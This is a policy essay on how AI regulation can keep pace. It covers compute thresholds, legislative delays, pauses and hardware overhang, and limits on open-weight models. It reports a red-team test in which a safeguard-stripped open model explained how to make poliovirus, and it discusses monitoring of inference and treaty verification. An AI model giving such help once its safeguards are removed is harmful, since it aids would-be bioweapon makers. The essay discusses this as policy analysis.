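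The Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership that includes the United States and Britain, no longer rely on a long window. In June 2026 their cybersecurity agencies called on organisations to prepare for faster and larger attacks. Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning people, and agreed.

Extra money helps defenders least when an attack doesn't depend on a flaw they can fix. For example, a company with an excellent model of proteins may still fail to find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse model. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers, and to work out how to restrict them before they spread.

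## Whether rules can be written to keep pace

Since Congress cannot pass a major AI law in the few months before open models catch up, governments must rely mostly on the rules already in place when a warning comes. Whether those rules still fit depends on how long they took to write and how they define the models they cover.

### How long recent laws have taken

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. The first version regulated AI by its uses, much as product-safety law does. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators made major last-minute revisions to cover generative AI, as Hadfield (2026) recounts in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The table compares it with California's SB 53 and the SAFE AI draft in Congress.

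| Rules | Proposed | Begin to apply | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on the worst uses of AI | April 2021 | February 2025 | 46 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 |
| EU power to enforce those duties | April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems in products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 88 |
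| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| Most of the SAFE AI draft | Not yet introduced | 18 months after passage | More than 18 |

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Even the postponement took eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission wanted technical standards to be ready before the rules applied, so the delay was in writing the detailed instructions that companies need to comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that Brussels only gave itself more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems almost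 unchanged.

The postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. These powers took effect 45 months after the release of ChatGPT.

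California was much faster, partly because it required less. SB 53 mainly makes companies publish the kind of safety framework that several of them already published voluntarily. The process took almost two years if counted from the introduction of the bill's predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

A president can act even faster. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

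Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after Kimi K3. At that pace, it would release three or four more models in the time SB 53 took, and five during the SAFE AI draft's 18 months. Not every release is a new generation. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but then reached GPT-6.2 in another 15. By that more generous measure, a state legislature can finish a modest law within one generation of models, but the EU could not.

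### What a compute threshold catches

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models get the heaviest duties. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's is 10^26, the same as in Biden's order. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute thresholds for this reason, and because a number leaves less room for argument.

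A compute threshold is only a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows models becoming especially dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 used that figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Regulators also have to trust the compute totals companies report. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent way to check them.

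Crossing the EU's threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Act's real test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could do this for ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

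### How thresholds go out of date

Suppose legislators set a threshold *T* equal to the largest training run of the day. The largest run grows about fivefold a year, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years,

largest run = *T* × 5^*t*

compute needed for the original ability = *T* ÷ *a*^*t*.

After 18 months, the delay in the SAFE AI draft, the largest run is 11 times the threshold. A new model then needs only a fifth of the threshold to match the models that worried legislators if *a* is 3, and about a thirtieth if *a* is 10. The threshold therefore covers models behind the frontier and can miss new ones that are as capable as those legislators were worried about.

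Two forecasts show how quickly the number of covered models could grow:

| Threshold | Forecaster | Date | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | GovAI | End of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10–80) |
| 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI | 2030 | 235 (61–528) |

The first comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The others come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch extrapolated the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models published each year, then used the historical spread of model sizes to estimate how many would pass each threshold. The ranges in brackets run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms and spreads among many developers. The largest computing cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion in the first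 scenario and about $1 trillion in the second.

Epoch AI counted only models notable enough for its database, and it counted versions further trained from the same base model, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as one. A regulator that treated every version separately would have many more to deal with. But one company may make several of the 235 models on the list, so there may be fewer than 235 companies to supervise.

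Thresholds also miss capable models. By Epoch's rough estimates, GPT-5 falls below California's threshold, and Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, falls below even the EU's. A threshold based on cost can become outdated even faster. The final version of SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock (2026) think in *Radical Optionality* that this would have made the bill's definition more or less obsolete. The comparison is a little unfair because the $6 million leaves out earlier experiments, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion.

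A developer can also add ability after training. A model that reasons for longer, tries a problem many times or works with copies of itself can do better without changing its weights. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Even a much smaller effect would matter, because neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's order attached any duty to inference.

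Even the total compute used in training is hard to define. OpenAI trained its reasoning models partly on data from other models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute used to produce that data should count. Distillation raises the same question, because if the law counts only the student model's training, a developer can copy much of a very large model's skill and stay well under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how to treat failed training runs, models that keep learning after release, and models whose design an AI system discovered. Legislators could settle each of these questions, but companies would have a reason to arrange their work around the answers.

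### Thresholds that move

The obvious remedy is to let an agency change the threshold. The Commission already has this power, and can raise the EU's threshold without a new law. France and Germany wanted it to do so in 2025 to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. In February 2026 the Commission had reviewing the threshold among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April it still had not committed to a change, and tens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

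An agency that can update a rule quickly may therefore still not do so. Winter and Bullock are right that an agency is more likely to do so than a legislature, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They accept that agencies answer less directly to voters, and that the Supreme Court has limited how much power Congress can give them. SB 1047 began with a definition that an agency could update more easily. Its sponsors probably added the fixed cost limit because start-ups wanted assurance that the law would not later apply to them.

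A threshold could instead follow the frontier automatically, for example by covering every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. In Epoch's median forecast, about 11 notable models a year would qualify in 2030, compared with the total of 235 above a fixed 10^26, so a small agency could examine each one properly.

However, a model that can break into hospital networks can still do so two years later, when a moving threshold no longer covers it and many more developers can build one like it. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, which Ansari reports as one recommendation, would have removed the automatic presumption from GPT-5. A moving threshold is therefore useful for finding out what the newest models can do, but it is a poor way to control an ability that regulators already know is dangerous.

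Hadfield's proposal uses a moving threshold in the first way. Before deploying any model beyond the current frontier, developers would register it and tell the government confidentially about its size, training data, test results and known risks, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that buy the model or its services would have to check that its registration was valid, so suspending the registration could quickly stop most sales. This would work against a foreign company that wants customers in the country but would do little about someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately. Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check registration for purely internal use.

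### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. In their sample law, a developer comes under supervision if it spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI, or plans to. This threshold should need fewer updates because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Supervising companies would also cover dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as a stolen algorithm, a disloyal employee or two models that are harmful only in combination.

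They compare AI with banking and medicine. A drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by changing how it operates, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI companies keep changing their models, safeguards and internal uses, so the banking approach suits a closed developer better. It suits an open-weight model much less well, because the developer no longer controls how people use the model after release.

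A spending trigger misses cheap models. The start-up that made ESM3 spent far less than $1 billion a year, and a group that removes the safeguards from an open model may spend almost nothing. The definition of qualifying research also leaves companies some room to reclassify their costs. These gaps matter less if the purpose is to monitor frontier development. Anthropic spends many times $1 billion a year on computing alone, so it could not get below the threshold by reclassifying costs.

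California already combines the two methods, since SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers above both a revenue threshold and a training compute threshold. This protects small companies, but a developer below either threshold escapes those duties. A law that applied to developers above either threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but burden more harmless ones.

### Rules triggered by what a model can do

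A rule could also apply when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, however its developer trained it. This would cover small models, distillation and extra inference, provided testers gave the model the tools and time that real users would give it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a rule gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one brings new legal duties. Regulators depend on these companies for much of what they know, so less testing would leave regulators much less informed. Researchers also disagree about which behaviour is alarming and how to measure it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that no set of tests can cover every risk.

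The first objection applies mainly when companies choose whether to test. A law could make testing compulsory for every developer above a low compute threshold and give outside evaluators access to the model. Regulators would then use compute to determine who gets tested, and the results to decide what to do next. Ansari similarly sees thresholds as a useful first screen but not sufficient on their own. A compute threshold would still miss small specialised models, so officials would need the power to bring in models below it, as the Commission can under the AI Act. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the EU's AI Office has the staff to do this if many more companies start making frontier models by different methods.

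Writing good tests takes time as well. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set only the required outcomes and license private companies to work out the tests and other requirements. One outcome might be that a model does not make it easier for a terrorist to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Each developer would choose a licensed company, and the government would revoke the company's licence if its methods failed to deliver the outcome. Competition among the licensed companies should keep the tests current, but it could also reward the most lenient company. The government would need experts who could tell whether a company was lenient or efficient, and the proposal is partly meant to address a shortage of government experts.

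Regulators could also target inference directly by having cloud companies and AI services monitor how customers use models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict this use and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a state running its own model. Fine-tuning could also remove any safeguard inside the model, so this approach has the same weakness as other controls on open weights. Monitoring inference also intrudes more on privacy than counting training compute, since it may involve looking at individual requests.

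### Powers prepared in advance

Winter and Bullock start from the possibility that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution will arrive within ten years. They argue that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will make some regulation inevitable, and that building a competent agency takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now but prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They call this policy "radical optionality", and it is radical because they would spend almost any amount of public money on preparation.

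Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals are practical. AI companies would report to the federal government on their strongest models, and the law would protect employees who reveal serious dangers. CAISI would get a permanent legal basis and more money. The government would hire more specialists, set security standards for model weights, and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. Congress would not override state laws until it had a replacement. Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be tiny. Under a reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months.

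Some oppose strict rules now because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992 Congress regulated digital home taping, and personal computers soon made the law almost irrelevant. Supporters of stricter rules can answer that a useless law about tape recorders did little harm, but waiting too long to regulate a dangerous model could do a lot of harm.

Better information and staff would help a government recognise a danger sooner, but officials would also need legal authority to act. If Congress had to pass a new law at that point, the preparation would have saved only part of the delay. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect when a specified condition is met, which could provide that authority in time if Congress passed them beforehand. But they deliberately leave out a large expansion of emergency powers, because a government could use such powers to punish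 its opponents. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries against an American company over a contract.

That is a good reason to limit emergency powers, but not to do without them. For example, a law could let officials suspend one model for 30 days after a specified test result and require a court to approve any extension. The company would know the conditions in advance, and officials would have less room to invent a pretext. The Commission's new powers are closer to this than anything in American federal law, although they mostly concern models on the European market.

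### Making the next model wait

A mandatory wait, such as Amodei's 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next, would slow the technology rather than speed up the law. Its effect depends heavily on what counts as "much stronger". If the law defined it as the ability to complete hacking tasks twice as long, a 90-day wait would allow at most four doublings a year, a 16-fold increase. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the actual increase was about sixfold a year. The wait would therefore allow progress well above that rate and would mainly prevent a sudden acceleration in which AI systems produced several new generations within a few months.

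The wait would still slow development somewhat, because the company would have to work without its best model for 90 days at a time. But 90 days is too short to pass an ordinary law, so the wait is useful only if evaluators are ready to test the model and officials already have the power to act on the results.

If American companies lead a foreign rival by three months, a 90-day wait could also use up most of that lead, unless the rival accepted a similar rule or depended on American models to keep up. Because a fixed wait is the same for small and large improvements, it gives developers a reason to improve each new model as much as they can. Evaluators might then have fewer models to test but a bigger improvement to assess in each one.

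### The case for relying on existing law

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that legislators should stop trying to keep up with new technology. He thinks people repeatedly respond to new technologies with wonder, then fear, then regulation. The Catholic Church, for example, at first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later feared it. Novels, comic books, films, radio and video games all caused similar alarm. Dickinson expects most special laws about AI to become outdated and protect large companies. He would rather use the general law of contracts, injuries and crimes, which already covers fraud committed with a chatbot.

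Part of Dickinson's case is that officials cannot gather enough scattered and changing information to write detailed rules for a new industry, and that the largest companies have the most influence over what they write. The rules then hurt small competitors most. When Mississippi made social media companies verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Dickinson also warns of ossification, in which agencies have to follow so many procedures to change a rule that they leave it alone or issue informal guidance instead. The EU's slow review of its compute threshold is the kind of delay he warns about.

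Laws about particular uses of AI provide some of his best evidence. The EU postponed its high-risk rules before most of them took effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, the bill might have required a small business to write both before advertising a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Existing laws against discrimination could deal with much of the harm the bill was meant to address.

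General law is less suited to rare and very large harms. Like Scherer's liability plan, it is a realistic remedy against OpenAI or Google, but not against an anonymous group running an altered open model. Courts also take many years and many cases to develop general rules. This gradual correction works well for faulty products, but would be little help with a model that could contribute to an epidemic.

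Existing law also gives officials little information before any harm occurs. Winter and Bullock note that releasing a model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, without any warning, would probably have been legal. A company that discovered such skills in a model it used only internally would have harmed no one, so nobody would have grounds to sue and a regulator might never hear of it. Dickinson's objections are strongest against detailed rules about how people may use AI, and much weaker against a short law that makes the largest developers report what they find.

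## Whether it is safer to build early, while computing power is scarce

A rule that arrives in time may still backfire if it delays AI software while chips keep improving. Some people who worry about AI therefore want developers to build advanced systems early, when computing power is expensive and progress has to be slow. They fear a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines in *Hardware overhang* as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. Many copies of the first such system could then run at once, whereas if the software comes first, powerful AI starts out expensive and rare.

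The case against holding AI back has five premises:

1. Chips improve and accumulate while rules restrain AI software.
2. The rules end suddenly, or somebody escapes them.
3. Developers can quickly turn the accumulated chips into better AI.
4. A sudden advance is more dangerous than a gradual one.
5. The extra danger outweighs whatever people gained from the delay.

People often leave out the fifth premise. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* objects that critics of a pause rarely make clear whether they think it would do net harm or only help less than it seems to. Someone who accepts only the first four premises may still have good reason to support a pause.

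Goertzel and Pitt made an early version of this argument, which did not involve a pause. They argued that the same ideas about AGI would produce results more slowly in 2012 than ten years later, because hardware, programming languages and algorithms keep improving. They thought work begun early would move slowly enough for ethical theory to keep up, and would take place before careless developers could rely on brute force. They also hoped that a community of AGIs would correct any member that went wrong, but admitted that this would fail if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest.

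Kaushal and Nolan, writing for Brookings, gave a different reason to build early. They argued that a hostile AI would be less dangerous if it arrived before advanced nanotechnology or bioengineering, just as nuclear weapons would have been less dangerous without intercontinental missiles. This argument does not depend on computing power being scarce. It is weak if advanced AI would speed up those technologies, because the safer period would then be short. Delay also gives people time to develop defences.

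### What builds up during a three-year pause

The table shows how many times larger each quantity would become if nobody trained a stronger model for three years while everything else continued at current rates. It includes one-year and five-year pauses for comparison. For the stock of chips, it uses the recent growth rate of quarterly sales, which the stock's own growth rate should approach.

| What grows | Yearly rate | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
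|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 49% | 1.5 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| World stock of AI computing power | 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 15.6 | 98 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, lower estimate | 3-fold | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, higher estimate | 10-fold | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Take a developer that used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a 100-day training run just before the pause. If it keeps its share of the world's computing power, its next 100-day run can use

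5 × 10^26 × 15.6 = 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

The largest training runs have been growing fivefold a year, so a 15.6-fold increase normally takes about 20 months. After the pause, it would take little more than three months. The developer would still fall well short of the old trend, which would have reached 125 times the size of the original run.

Better algorithms could add more to the overhang than better chips would. If research continued during a three-year pause and efficiency rose threefold a year, the same amount of computation would accomplish 27 times as much by the end. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists both kinds of overhang among the ways a pause could go wrong, and adds that the world would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems.

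Some estimates of the hardware effect are too high. A reader of *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing after three years, assuming three new generations of gaming chips, each four times better than the last. At the current rate of improvement, it would buy 3.3 times as much.

### Whether companies would keep buying chips

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* gives reasons to doubt that chips would keep improving as quickly if AI development were halted. AI is a major market for advanced chips, so a halt would reduce funding for improving them. Investors and students might also leave the field because they could not be sure that a temporary ban would end.

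The group searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause that an outside event had caused, followed by rapid catching up. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, and from 1963 jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. But record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the pause in racing did not slow the engines' development. Similarly, advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter rules would cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. They don't expect the millionfold fall needed to reach the level costs would be at now if the 1960s trend had continued.

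One reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not frontier development stops. The objection is fair, because a lack of precedents is weak evidence if few of the other technologies depended so heavily on one improving input.

How many chips accumulate during a pause depends mostly on what the pause forbids. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes the simplest option as making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. They would keep earning money and have reason to keep buying chips. That demand could last, since the guest in a podcast interview summarised by Reed expected society to need years to make full use of existing models. Governments would probably prefer this kind of pause, because roughly 40% of the stock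 market depends on the AI build-out, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The easiest pause to adopt may therefore be the one that lets the most hardware accumulate. A long ban on both AI services and training would lead to a much smaller build-up.

### Whether developers could catch up at once

Temporary bans seldom end all at once. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different sources. A conference the next year replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still stricter than they were before the ban. But an AI treaty between rivals could collapse much faster. The AI Futures Project uses the phrase "dry tinder" for the unused computing power that would build up under such a treaty.

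Even if a limit on training compute ended suddenly, developers might not fully catch up to where they would have been without it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a team that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. They would also lack the revenue, data, staff and AI research tools that steady progress would have brought. Legislators can reduce the remaining danger by raising the limit in steps instead of letting it expire. A limit that rose fivefold a year would spread the developer's 15.6-fold increase over the usual 20 months.

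### Restricting chips as well as software

A government that fears an overhang could also slow hardware progress. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests this partly because abundant chips might let small teams build a superintelligence. It also considers having large, well-funded teams invest heavily in hardware so that one of them builds one first, but notes that this could speed up AI and leave less time for safety research.

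Recent treaty proposals do restrict hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor AI chips and restrict some research. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, as limiting growth to one doubling a year through tradable compute permits. If the stock of computing power grew at that rate, it would multiply by 8 in three years instead of by 15.6.

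Plan A also includes "mutually assured compute destruction" in case the agreement collapses. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, similarly suggests building approved data centres in places that are vulnerable to attack if cooperation fails. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Such measures would weaken the first premise considerably, but a treaty that invites attacks on data centres has obvious dangers.

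Growth in computing power can undermine a pause while it is still in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause development when one is six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After 24 months of growth in computing power, it would need only 5.74 months. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

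Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to 31.8 months, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. Gan assumes that computing power grows fourfold a year, so the limit would come later at the 2.5-fold rate. Still, a long pause probably needs restrictions on chips to remain stable.

### Time for safety research against a later jump

A jump would give safety researchers less time with the most advanced models and society less time to adapt to them. But a pause gives researchers more time before the jump. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on which effect is larger.

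Gan's scenario allows a rough comparison. It assumes that a year of safety research at the usual level of effort reduces the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A one-year pause then lowers the danger of later development unless the jump makes that development more than

1 / 0.36 ≈ 2.8 times

as dangerous as steady progress. For a three-year pause, the limit is 1 / 0.36³, or about 21 times. If safety research were half as productive, the limits would be about 1.7 and 4.6. If researchers could learn nothing without stronger models to study, a pause followed by any dangerous jump would do harm. Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan chose the figure to fit the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the comparison leaves out harm from existing models during the pause.

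The extra chips can also help with safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that spends half its computing power on making models more capable. If the company waits a year while its computing power quadruples, it can follow its original schedule with an eighth of the new total and use much of the rest for safety. In one version, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

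That plan works only if someone stops the company from using its new chips to go faster. The model also assumes that the danger of advancing depends on how far a company advances, and that speed matters only because it leaves less time to accumulate safety knowledge. The model therefore cannot test whether a sudden advance is dangerous for other reasons, such as an unprepared society.

A short pause late in development would avoid much of the problem, because researchers would have strong models to study and fewer chips would accumulate. When Bostrom considers only people now alive, he finds that the best policy under many of the assumptions he tries is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. However, someone has to recognise the right moment to pause, and the AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI can fully automate software engineering,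 developers may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

### Whether software is still the missing part

The original worry about overhang made the most sense when computers seemed nearly powerful enough for advanced AI and scientists lacked the right program. Today's developers use new chips about as fast as they can get them. *Against argument from overhang risk* treated the chip shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not produce a sharp jump. A shortage shows that few chips are idle now, but a pause in training would free many of the chips now in use and leave time to make more.

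*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete and assumes that better software also depends on hardware for experiments. In the model, halving the growth in computing power halves the growth rate of task length. If this is right, restricting chips slows software too, so it delays AI without building up an overhang. The paper acknowledges that its assumption is contestable and that it rules out an AI that rapidly improves its own software without more chips. Such an AI could use existing chips to advance suddenly even if there had never been a pause.

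Building early does not keep powerful AI rare. One reader of AI Impacts estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight. By that estimate, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training finished. Successful models also attract money for more chips. Goertzel and Pitt could treat cheap computing as something that would arrive whatever AI developers did, but the developers' success now helps to end the scarcity that was supposed to make early development safe.

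### The argument for stopping research first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, draw the opposite lesson from improving efficiency. In *Why a research ban?*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that governments must stop research into better algorithms before people can train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. After that, they say, a ban would have to be much more intrusive and would fail sooner. To show how much one idea can do, they cite a 2017 paper whose algorithm made it practical to train today's language models.

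Better algorithms could greatly shorten the time until a home computer can do a large training run. Suppose a home computer can sustain 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 160,000 times that. If chips improve by 49% a year and algorithms stay the same, it would take about 30 years before a home computer could do the equivalent of that run within a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the wait falls to about 8 years, and at tenfold to about 4.4. These figures ignore memory limits and the difficulty of making a method designed for huge clusters work on one machine, so the real wait could be much longer.

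Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking. They guess that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and that police and intelligence agencies would handle the rest. That may be realistic within one country, but a foreign government could run and protect a secret research programme. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such programmes would itself be frightening.

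Carlsmith also considers how soon a secret programme could catch up with a paused leader. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a programme with 10% of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. If the requirement falls tenfold each year, the programmes would need one year and two years respectively. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people and chips would be working on them. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but that continuing research might defeat a pause lasting decades.

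## The case for and against restricting open models

Few governments are considering a ban on AI research, but several are considering limits on publishing or using model weights. People describe at least five different measures as restrictions on open models:

| Measure | Who has to comply | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | Developers in the country | Before publication |
| Licence above a set level of ability | Developers of the most capable models | After testing, before publication |
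| Delayed release | Developers, for a fixed period | Between finishing a model and publishing it |
| Export control on weights | Anyone who sends weights abroad or gives foreigners access | When the weights or the access cross a border |
| Limits on foreign models | Domestic hosting sites, cloud companies and businesses | After a foreign developer has published |

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence, in the form of approval before release. Export control is harder to classify. Posting weights on a public website makes them available in every country at once, so an export control is in practice a ban on release if it covers published weights, and does nothing about open models if it exempts them. Limits on foreign models come too late to keep the weights from anyone who has already downloaded them. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether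 a government could carry out a ban, and what a ban would mean for countries that want control over the technology they depend on.

### The argument for restriction

The case for restriction has three premises:

1. Some abilities help attackers more than defenders.
2. Nobody can recall weights after publication.
3. A delay gives defenders time to prepare.

The second premise is true. The first is truer of help with biological weapons than of hacking skill, which defenders can also use. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon told a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered. The test shows that the safeguards offer little protection, but not whether the answer would have worked or gone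 beyond what is in a textbook.

The third premise depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months. After a delay of *d* months, the share repaired is

1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*).

| Time to repair half the systems | Repaired after a 3-month delay | Repaired after a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 88% | 98% |
| 3 months | 50% | 75% |
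| 12 months | 16% | 29% |

A browser that updates itself probably belongs near the top of the table, and old hospital equipment near the bottom. The formula also assumes that defenders know what to repair, so a delay helps much more if they can use the model before everyone else does.

The first and third premises are in tension. A delay helps most when defenders can use it to fix the problem, as they often can with software. Attackers have the greatest advantage when no fix exists, but in that case a delay mostly postpones the harm. Someone worried about biological weapons therefore needs a lasting limit on what developers may publish, which is much harder to maintain than a delay of a few months.

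### What export law can reach

When the United States first applied export controls to an AI model, the target was a closed developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards (Cody, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, 2026).

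The order had a doubtful legal basis. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had consistently held that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In its letter to Anthropic, the department treated remote use as an export anyway. The law also defines controlled technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.

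Users of open-weight models clearly receive the model itself, but American rules have exempted these models. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to an essay on LessWrong, the rule excluded every model with public weights, so it did not cover most open development. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

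Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The obvious ones are the domestic developer before a model is released and, after release, the suppliers of the chips and cloud services that a large model needs.

### Whether weights are speech

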